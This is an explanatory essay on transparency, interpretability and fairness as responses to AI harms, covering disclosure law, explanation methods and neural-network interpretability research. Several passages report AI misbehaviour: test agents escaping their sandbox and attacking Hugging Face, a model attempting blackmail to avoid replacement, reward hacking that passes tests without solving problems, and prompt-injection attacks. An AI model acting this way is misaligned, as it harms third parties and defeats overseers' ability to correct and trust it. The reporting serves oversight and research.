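# Transparency guidelines, interpretability tools and fairness criteria as responses to AI harms: what each covers and where each falls short

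## The three responses, the harms and what makes a standard enforceable

Transparency guidelines, interpretability tools and fairness criteria are three common responses to the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. A transparency guideline is a recommendation, code or voluntary commitment to publish information about an AI system or its maker. Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out why a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, produces a given output. A fairness criterion is a numerical condition that a system's decisions must meet across groups or individuals. Companies, governments and researchers have promoted all three since about 2016. Critics generally accept that they are useful but argue that they cannot replace rules that set a limit, let someone check compliance and penalize violations.

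An automated decision often involves a developer, which builds the system, and a deployer, which uses it on people, though sometimes one company is both. When an employer ranks job applicants with a program bought from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, while the deployer knows which applicants were turned away.

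### Three questions about a system

Transparency means disclosing what someone has built and how. Developers usually do this in a model card, where they report a model's intended uses, test results and known risks. A system card covers the same information and the product built around the model. A company can decline to share this information unless a law imposes a disclosure duty, which is an obligation to publish or report it.

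Interpretability tools address the narrower question of why a system produced a particular output. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know which facts in her file counted against her, and she cannot learn this from a general description of the model. With older, rule-based software, a programmer could point to the rule that produced the refusal. A system that learns from data finds its own patterns, and even its developer may be unable to say which of them determined a given decision. Post-hoc explanation methods produce an account of the output afterwards without changing the model. Mechanistic interpretability methods study a neural network's internal activity to identify what it represents and computes.

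The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes slightly finer distinctions. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. In common usage, "interpretability" covers both the how and the why.

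Fairness criteria are used to check whether a system treats some groups worse than others, which an overall average can hide. Suppose a system makes mistakes about 2% of people overall. It may be wrong about 1% of a group that makes up four-fifths of the population and about 6% of the remaining fifth, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. Comparing the groups reveals the gap, but the several formulas for doing so can give conflicting results. They also don't capture every problem. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are fairly even across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

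A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. But the agency adds that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has those qualities, and that accountability requires transparency. Much of the argument for disclosure depends on that second point.

### The harms at issue

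Evidence that AI systems harm people had built up well before chatbots. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) lists restricted access to healthcare and loans, excessive surveillance and wrongful accusations of crime. Newer systems have caused further harms. Six kinds of harm need separate treatment, because a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

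Unexplained decisions are the simplest harm. A bank refuses a loan based on a model's score and can tell the applicant only that the score was too low. The refusal may be correct, but she cannot spot a mistake in her file or contest the result.

Discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. If an employer's ranking program was trained on ten years of hiring decisions in which managers preferred men, it may continue to rank women below equally qualified men. Error is a separate harm. If police arrest a man because face-matching software confused him with a thief, he has suffered a serious wrong whether or not the software makes such mistakes equally often for every group.

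Some systems do harm by working as their makers intend. A government might commission cameras that pick out members of a persecuted minority on the street. The developer could document the cameras thoroughly and explain every match, and they would still harm the people they identify. Greater accuracy would increase that harm.

In other cases a third party causes the harm, as when a fraudster writes scam messages with a general-purpose chatbot that its developer built for ordinary work. In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery made without consent. They consider these harms well documented but note that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

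The last harm involves AI agents, which are systems that use models and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach. OpenAI could not have disclosed its agents' role before it knew about it, so publication alone would have come too late for Hugging Face.

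### Duty, threshold, checker, consequence

An enforceable standard is a requirement on the conduct or results of a company or public body. It has four parts. A duty states who must do what, and a threshold separates compliance from breach. Someone must have enough access to check which side of the threshold the system falls on. Finally, a breach must have a consequence, such as a fine, damages or an order to stop.

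A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the threshold. A welfare agency uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims, and stops payment on each flagged claim while officials investigate. In one year, the model wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 honest claims, so 5,000 people temporarily lose their income.

Suppose the law requires the agency to publish its error rate. The agency complies by publishing a rate of 5%, and complies again the next year by publishing a rate of 8%. Newspapers, claimants' lawyers or legislators may use the figure to force a change, but the law does not require one. Now suppose the law instead caps the error rate at 2%. At 5% the agency is in breach and must improve the model or stop using it. This rule limits how much harm is lawful, though at that limit the agency could still wrongly flag 2,000 people a year.

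Disclosure duties are therefore enforceable in a limited sense. A law can require an agency to publish its error rate by a certain date, let an inspector test the figure, and fine the agency if it publishes nothing or a false figure. Such a law has all four parts of an enforceable standard, but they apply only to publishing the rate. An agency that accurately reported a 5% error rate on time would not be fined for the errors themselves.

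The threshold must specify which error rate it limits, because a "2% cap on errors" could mean two different rules. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent claims arrive alongside the 100,000 honest ones, and the model catches all the fraudulent ones. If the cap applies to the share of honest claims that the agency flags, it permits 2,000 wrongful flags, which would make two out of every three people under investigation innocent. If it applies to the share of flags that are wrong, it permits about 20 wrongful flags.

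A threshold can be set in words rather than numbers. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court decides whether a company's conduct fits those words. Voluntary frameworks tend to let the organisations that follow them set the threshold. NIST, for example, recommends that people use their judgment in choosing both the measures and the precise threshold values.

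A checker without access can do little. Checking usually takes the form of an audit, in which someone other than the team that built a system examines the system or company against stated criteria. California's dealings with OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack show how this can fail. The state sued the company in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they concern an attorney general with the legal power to demand documents, which a customer or journalist reading a system card lacks.

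In the same lawsuit, California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company with over a billion users. A court might count violations quite differently. The state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits and binding orders to stop the alleged practices, which could cost OpenAI far more.

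Most current practice falls short when measured against the four parts. Many developers of the most capable models publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework can contain real thresholds, but without a law requiring compliance, the company that wrote it also judges whether it has complied and may rewrite it. In February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legally required.

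### How the three responses became the standard ones

The voluntary approach took hold in a few years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for documents setting out ethical principles for AI and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had its own document in the collection.

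Transparency was the most common of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness came second with 68, followed by avoiding harm and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47. The researchers counted explainability and interpretability under transparency, along with disclosure, so the figure of 73 combines two of the three responses and does not show how many documents favoured each.

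Although the guidelines used similar terms, they differed in what they recommended. Those that called for more disclosure differed on whether it should cover source code, data use, system limitations or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also wrote considerably less about discrimination than about fairness and bias. Of the documents, 24 addressed only the issuer's own members or employees. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear who should enforce ethical oversight, and they noted a suspicion, already current in 2019, that companies were using soft policy to avoid regulation.

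Jessica Fjeld, of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, also noticed the growing number of documents, and recalled hearing of a new set of principles "every other day" in early 2018 (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Fjeld recognised some recurring vocabulary and wondered how similar the texts really were. In January 2020 Fjeld and colleagues published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 36 documents. Their sample is smaller than that of Jobin and colleagues because they chose prominent texts rather than trying to collect everything.

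A research field grew up alongside the guidelines. Its main conference is named for fairness, accountability and transparency, and Sloane and Wüllhorst report that it accepted 503 papers in 2022, up from 63 in 2018. Lawmakers adopted the same vocabulary. Sloane and Wüllhorst read 129 AI rules, in force or proposed, from Europe, the United States and Canada, dating from July 2016 to October 2023. They found that lawmakers treated transparency as a central means of reducing harm. Nine-tenths of the rules were American, and the researchers defined "transparency" broadly enough to include audits and human involvement in decisions. They studied what the rules required and did not measure the effects, so the finding is evidence of what legislators believed would work.

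Principles probably appealed partly for practical reasons. A company or ministry can issue them without waiting for a legislature, and a commitment to openness applies as easily to a hospital as to a bank. A numerical limit has to suit a particular use, and someone has to defend the number.

Supporters of the three responses can also point to a real difficulty with early limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Publication and explanation can help gather evidence in the meantime. Critics answer that this interim period has lasted since 2016, and that a person whom a system wrongly accuses gains little from an accurate account of how often that happens. The two sides disagree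 about whether publishing, explaining and comparing can replace binding limits or can only help people write and enforce them.

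## The case for disclosure first

People who want governments to start with disclosure argue that legislators cannot set a sensible limit on a risk they know little about, and that developers hold most of the relevant information. They conclude that lawmakers should make developers publish first, then use what they learn to set limits. They rarely claim that disclosure is enough. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), a critique of the European Union's draft AI law, calls it "an indispensable first step", though not sufficient on its own. A court, parliament or newspaper needs reliable information before it can question anyone.

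Advocates of disclosure first point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and the false accusations left families bankrupt and put thousands of children in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Disclosure would not have repaid the families, but without it they could not identify what they were disputing.

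### What developers publish

The oldest of the standard documents is the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. The creators of a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. A firm planning to train face-matching software could learn from a datasheet that most of the photographs in a dataset show light-skinned people, and find other photographs before building anything.

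Margaret Mitchell and colleagues did the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card covers the model's details and intended use, its training and test data, performance measures, ethical considerations and warnings. It also lists factors likely to affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type. It reports results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, because a model can perform well on women overall and on older people overall but badly on older women.

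System cards for today's general-purpose models are much longer. The one that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 covers models that the company has since replaced, but it shows the main fields:

- Training: a general account of the data sources and methods, without the dataset itself.
- Safeguards: how often the models refuse harmful requests, and whether they show political or social bias.
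- Agent safety: whether an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. Opus 4 resisted 71% of such attacks in one set of tests, and 89% with extra safeguards switched on.
- Alignment: signs of deception or other unwanted goals. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement in 84% of runs.
- Reward hacking: whether the models cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
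- Welfare: an exploratory look at the model's apparent preferences.
- Dangerous capabilities: tests of biological, cyber and autonomous abilities, which Anthropic compares with the thresholds in its safety framework. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter protections against weapons misuse, so it applied them.

Anthropic reported the blackmail result even though few customers would have discovered it and the company had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Still, the company chose the tests and wrote the account. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original material, from communication, in which the organisation describes material it keeps hidden. A system card is mostly communication in this sense. Raw test records would be harder to read, but they would give the developer less room to choose a flattering version.

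The right document depends on the reader. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it should inform. Their example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which describes cases such as a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Security teams and rival developers can use such details to look for similar activity on their own systems. A patient or job applicant could do very little with them. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.)

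### Who receives what under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this practice into disclosure duties. They apply to different companies and are being phased in.

| Provision | What it requires | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, supply instructions for use | Deployers | Not yet applicable |
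| Article 50 | Developers and deployers give notice of AI systems and label some AI-generated content | The people who meet the system or see the content | Applicable since August 2026 |
| Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models document them and summarise their training data | Regulators, companies building on the model and, for the summary, the public | Applicable since August 2025, with extra time for older models |
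| Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Companies that sign fill in a standard form about each model | Regulators and companies building on the model | Voluntary |

The instructions that Article 13 requires resemble a model card. They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. An employer could use them to compare hiring programs, but Article 13 does not entitle applicants to a copy. The duty was due to start in August 2026. An amendment that the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed in May 2026 delays it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts.

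Article 50 requires disclosure directly to the public. A developer must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. A deployer must label deepfakes and tell people when it is using a system to read their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. The article has exceptions, including some for police work, and developers of older content generators had a few extra months to add the marks. These notices disclose the use of AI but do not have to state how often the system is wrong.

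Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and to give companies building on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The maker must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose what the act calls systemic risk.

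The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice includes a form that companies can use to meet the documentation duties. The form covers the model's size, design, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use, and shows who is entitled to each entry. A company building a tutoring app on the model gets the information it needs to connect to the model and use it, while some details, such as energy use, go only to regulators. The code encourages companies to consider publishing more but does not require it.

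The training-data summary is therefore the main part outsiders can read. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, the hope behind it and a similar California law is that copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers can check whether a company respected their interests, and that customers can choose between systems. Orr doubts that the current mandates achieve this, because a list of contents leaves out how and why a company chose and prepared the data. A novelist might learn that a developer used "books" without learning whether it used hers.

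A disclosure rule's definitions matter as much as the fields it lists. Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the Institute for Law & AI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this duty depends on a single definition. A developer that reads that definition narrowly may report nothing. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared laws and bills up to June 2026 and found broad agreement forming on how to govern frontier models, but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope.

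### How publishing is supposed to change conduct

The most developed account of why disclosure might work, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), predates modern AI. It studies American laws that make organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices. Such laws set no limit on the product itself. If they work, they do so through what the book calls an action cycle, in which users change their choices because of the information, and the organisation that disclosed it notices the change and responds.

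Suppose clinics buy AI software that listens to consultations and writes the medical notes. A law requires every vendor to test its product on the same set of recordings and publish the share of notes with a medically important error, separately for patients with local accents and patients with foreign accents. Vendor A reports error rates of 1% for local accents and 11% for foreign ones. Vendor B reports 4% for both.

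To be useful to clinics, the figures first have to be accurate, come from a common test, and be available at the time of purchase. If each vendor could pick its own recordings, A could pick easy ones. Someone also has to check the figures and penalise false ones. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure laws do not work without enforcement, though some advocates present them as a way to avoid its cost.

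Next, the clinic has to understand the figures and act on them. If a fraction *p* of its patients have foreign accents, A's overall error rate is 1% × (1 − *p*) + 11% × *p*, which exceeds B's 4% when *p* is more than 30%. At a clinic where half the patients have foreign accents, A would get 6% of notes wrong. Over 20,000 notes a year, that is 1,200 bad notes against B's 800. Switching also has to be practical. A manager may stay with A because B costs more or does not work with the clinic's records system, while patients bear most of the harm from a bad note.

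Vendor A then has to notice that it is losing customers and work out why. If it blames its prices, it may offer a discount and leave the errors uncorrected. Fung and colleagues describe similar problems in other industries: a food company may think shoppers are responding to a rival's advertising when they are reacting to sugar content, and a carmaker with a three- or four-year design cycle cannot quickly fix a vehicle that rates badly for rollovers.

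Finally, A's response has to reduce the harm. A might collect more recordings of foreign accents and cut the 11% error rate to 5%, which would bring the clinic's total down to 600 bad notes a year. But it might also tune its software to the test recordings, or stop selling to clinics with many immigrant patients. Fung and colleagues say that a policy has effects when people change their behaviour, but is effective only when those changes significantly advance its purpose.

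The cycle can also work perfectly and still leave some patients badly served. At a clinic where only 20% of patients have foreign accents, A makes errors in 3% of notes overall and B in 4%. A manager who wants the fewest errors will buy A, and patients with foreign accents will continue to have errors in 11% of their notes. A rule capping errors at 5% for every group would prevent that sale until A improved.

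Disclosure has some advantages that this example leaves out. A company may fix a problem before publication to avoid embarrassment, without waiting for customers to leave. Not every user has to read the figures, because a patients' group or trade magazine can turn them into a simple ranking. Busuioc and colleagues also note that lawyers, academics and campaigners can raise the alarm for people who lack the time or expertise to do so.

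The American record is mixed but encouraging. Fung and colleagues judged three of eight disclosure systems highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. The best-known success is in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1998. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Diners see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can eat elsewhere.

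Most AI documents are more like one of the moderate cases, the safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals. Workers in one study understood only about 60% of the information on them. Another study found that only 51% of the sheets were even partly accurate in every section. A long system card on a developer's website has a similar problem, at least for ordinary users.

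Two of the three highly effective systems also depended heavily on existing rules. Public inspectors awarded the restaurant grades while checking compliance with hygiene codes. Banks had to publish data on mortgage lending by race, gender and income, and took the results seriously partly because regulators considered local lending when deciding whether to approve mergers. Under the third system, financial reporting, companies faced substantial civil and criminal penalties for false accounts. This record supports combining disclosure with inspection and penalties more than it supports introducing disclosure before them.

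### Evidence before limits

The argument for regulating the most capable models this way depends less on customers, because its supporters expect governments to be the main users of the information. They start from the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described.

Suppose a legislature had decided in 2023 that every chatbot must refuse a fixed list of 500 dangerous requests. Developers could have trained their models to refuse exactly those requests but still answer slight variations. The rule would also have missed agents that break into other companies' computers, because it covered only written answers. By the time such agents appeared, companies would have hired staff and built procedures around the rule, and replacing it would have required another vote. If the legislature had instead waited until it understood agents, the first serious break-ins might have come before any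 rule.

A disclosure duty is meant to be a safer choice under this uncertainty. Companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork if a risk turns out to be small, but the government will have test results and incident reports to base a rule on if it turns out to be large. Dean Ball, a policy writer who drafted model legislation of this kind, argues in *Be It Enacted* that frontier systems can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He thinks that risk justifies modest action now, but that detailed government instructions for reducing it would probably cause more problems than they solved.

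John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He compares new laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. He calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. It also gives legal force to safety commitments that would otherwise depend on a company's goodwill.

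California's version is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). A few months later, the state passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

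The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the report proposes that the law let them design their own risk management but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their precautions work, and lawmakers could use the results to write better rules. Two contributors have since joined AI developers, Cuéllar at Anthropic and Ball at OpenAI. Developers have an interest in laws that leave the choice of precautions to them, though this does not make the argument wrong.

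The 1986 American law on toxic pollution is a useful precedent for AI disclosure. It made factories report how many pounds of listed chemicals they released. Most home buyers and residents ignored the figures, as Fung and colleagues report, but Congress and federal regulators used them to justify stricter controls. Some large companies promised cuts of up to 90% as soon as the duty began, and reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade. Supporters of AI disclosure hope it will likewise give officials evidence they lack and prompt companies to act before new limits arrive.

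The same law shows why disclosures need to be verified. Nobody systematically audited the companies' figures, and some reported reductions came from new estimation methods rather than less pollution. Pounds were also a poor measure of danger, since a small release of one chemical can be worse than a large release of another. An AI developer could likewise report fewer dangerous results after switching to an easier test. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which would make such changes in method easier to detect.

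Supporters also have to explain when the first step ends. An analysis for a California Assembly committee records the objection that evidence about frontier risks is still too limited to justify regulation. Disclosure can weaken that objection by producing the missing evidence, but legislators can always ask for another year of data. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53. They want California to build up independent testing, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Busuioc and colleagues argue that when nobody acts on disclosed information, the fault lies with weak accountability, not transparency. That is a fair defence of disclosure, but it implies that somebody else must have the power and the will to act on the information.

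A legislature could deal with part of this problem by writing the second step into the first law. For the welfare agency in the earlier example, the law could require two years of audited error rates and then automatically impose a cap if the rate stayed above 2%. Legislators would still have to choose that number before seeing the evidence, though they could allow a regulator to revise it after the audits.

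## The case for interpretability

If the law capped the welfare agency's error rate, officials would know when its model made too many mistakes, but they might not know how to correct them. The model might be flagging people who had recently moved house, or people whose earnings a clerk had entered twice. The agency would have to change the model in the first case and correct its records in the second. Advocates of interpretability want tools that can distinguish such causes. They also argue that testers who see only a model's answers cannot be confident about how it will behave after the test.

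### Models simple enough to read

The most direct approach is to choose a model that needs no separate explanation. Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant 3 points for a missed payment in the past year, 2 points for debts above half her income and 1 point for less than a year in her job. It refuses anyone with 4 or more. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job has 4 points, so the bank turns her down. If she can show that the payment arrived on time, her total falls to 1 and she qualifies. Anyone can add up the points on paper, even if a computer chose them by analysing thousands of past loans.

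Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop building opaque models for decisions in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice and then trying to explain them. Rudin thinks such explanations are likely to prolong bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. One problem is that a separate explanation is useful because it is simpler than the model, so it will sometimes disagree with the model. If it always agreed, people could use the explanation to make decisions and would not need the model.

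*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the problem to machine learning's origins in tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online adverts, where a mistake does little harm. Organisations then used the same kinds of model where even one mistake could be unacceptable. During the California wildfires of 2018, for example, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. A person with asthma who was deciding whether to go outdoors could not check how the company had arrived at its figure.

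A bank might reply that its opaque model is more accurate. Rudin and others who favor readable models answer that most model builders never try to make one, so they don't know whether it would be less accurate. Suppose the opaque model misclassifies 4% of applicants and the readable one 4.1%. The bank could easily make up that difference if applicants spotted errors in their files. If the readable model misclassified 8%, the case for it would be much weaker. Rudin offers possible replacements for opaque models in computer vision, healthcare and criminal justice, but nobody has built a general-purpose chatbot that a person could check on paper.

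### Explaining one decision afterwards

Post-hoc explanations are for people who already have to deal with an opaque model. The three best-known methods require only submitting cases to the model and seeing its scores, so an outside auditor can use them without the developer's code.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, shows which facts matter most in the neighbourhood of one case. Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 0.4 to an applicant who earns $30,000 and has missed two payments, and the bank requires 0.5. LIME creates thousands of altered copies of her file, with slightly different incomes and payment records, and runs the bank's model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her. It then looks for a simple formula *g* that matches the bank's model *f* on those copies, by making this total as small as possible:

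sum over copies of [weight × (*f* − *g*)²] + a penalty for complexity

The resulting formula might add about 0.02 for each $1,000 of income and subtract 0.1 for each missed payment. For this applicant, that gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the bank's score. The formula holds only for people like her. Someone who earns $200,000 and has missed no payments would score 4, though the maximum is 1.

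SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the credit for a score among the facts used to calculate it. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose another bank's model uses only income and postcode. An applicant's score is 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with postcode alone and 0.9 with both. (Most models cannot run with a fact missing, so the software typically fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results.) The credit for each fact depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages the credit over every order.

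| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The credits add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Income alone adds 0.3 and postcode alone adds 0.2. The other 0.2 comes from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between the two. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations to score, so the software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. A regulator who saw that postcode had this much influence on thousands of applications might ask whether it was standing in for ethnicity.

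An applicant may care less about credit than about what would have changed the outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to answer that question. A program searches for an altered file *x′* that reaches the required score while staying as close as possible to the real file *x*. For the applicant with a score of 0.4, it minimises

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − 0.5)² + distance between *x* and *x′*

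where a large λ forces the search to reach 0.5. If the LIME formula above is still accurate that far from her file, she would have qualified with $5,000 more income or with one fewer missed payment. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the program compares dollars with missed payments, so the bank might sensibly report both. If she really missed only one payment, she now has grounds to contest the refusal. If the record is correct, she knows what to aim for. The bank does not have to reveal its model, which makes the method attractive to companies with trade secrets.

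### Looking inside large neural networks

Methods that score each input suit models that work from a short list of named facts. A request to a chatbot may contain thousands of words, and a score for each word would reveal little about how the model used them together. Researchers therefore study activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes between receiving a request and producing an answer.

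*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts how this work began with image models. Researchers found individual neurons, the network's basic units, that responded to cars or to wheels, and saw that the car neuron responded to wheels in the lower part of the image. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each, which researchers call superposition.

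A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to untangle those combinations and find which concepts are active at a given moment. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the entries. Suppose two neurons represent dogs as (1, 0), law as (0, 1) and music as (0.7, 0.7). An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could come from music at strength 1, or from dogs and law at strength 0.7 each. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but music has a total strength of 1, while dogs and law together have 1.4, so training favours music.

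Researchers call each entry a feature and label it by reading the passages in which it is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent. Even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the catalogue is far from complete. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote.

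Circuit tracing investigates how a model gets from one concept to the next, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million readable features. For a given request, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They then changed the same features in the original model to test the map.

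In one test, researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map of the model's internal features showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped the middle step. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a rhyme, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they tried.

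Tracing can also explain a fault well enough to correct it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm and for refusing requests were together drawing the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. They presented the work as preliminary.

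Maps of features take an expert to read, but a newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences, so an investigator can ask what information the model is carrying without knowing in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

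A description can do well on that score without being true or even readable. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, which keeps the verbalizer's language understandable, but its descriptions still contain made-up details. They therefore look for themes that recur across several activations and confirm them in other ways. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

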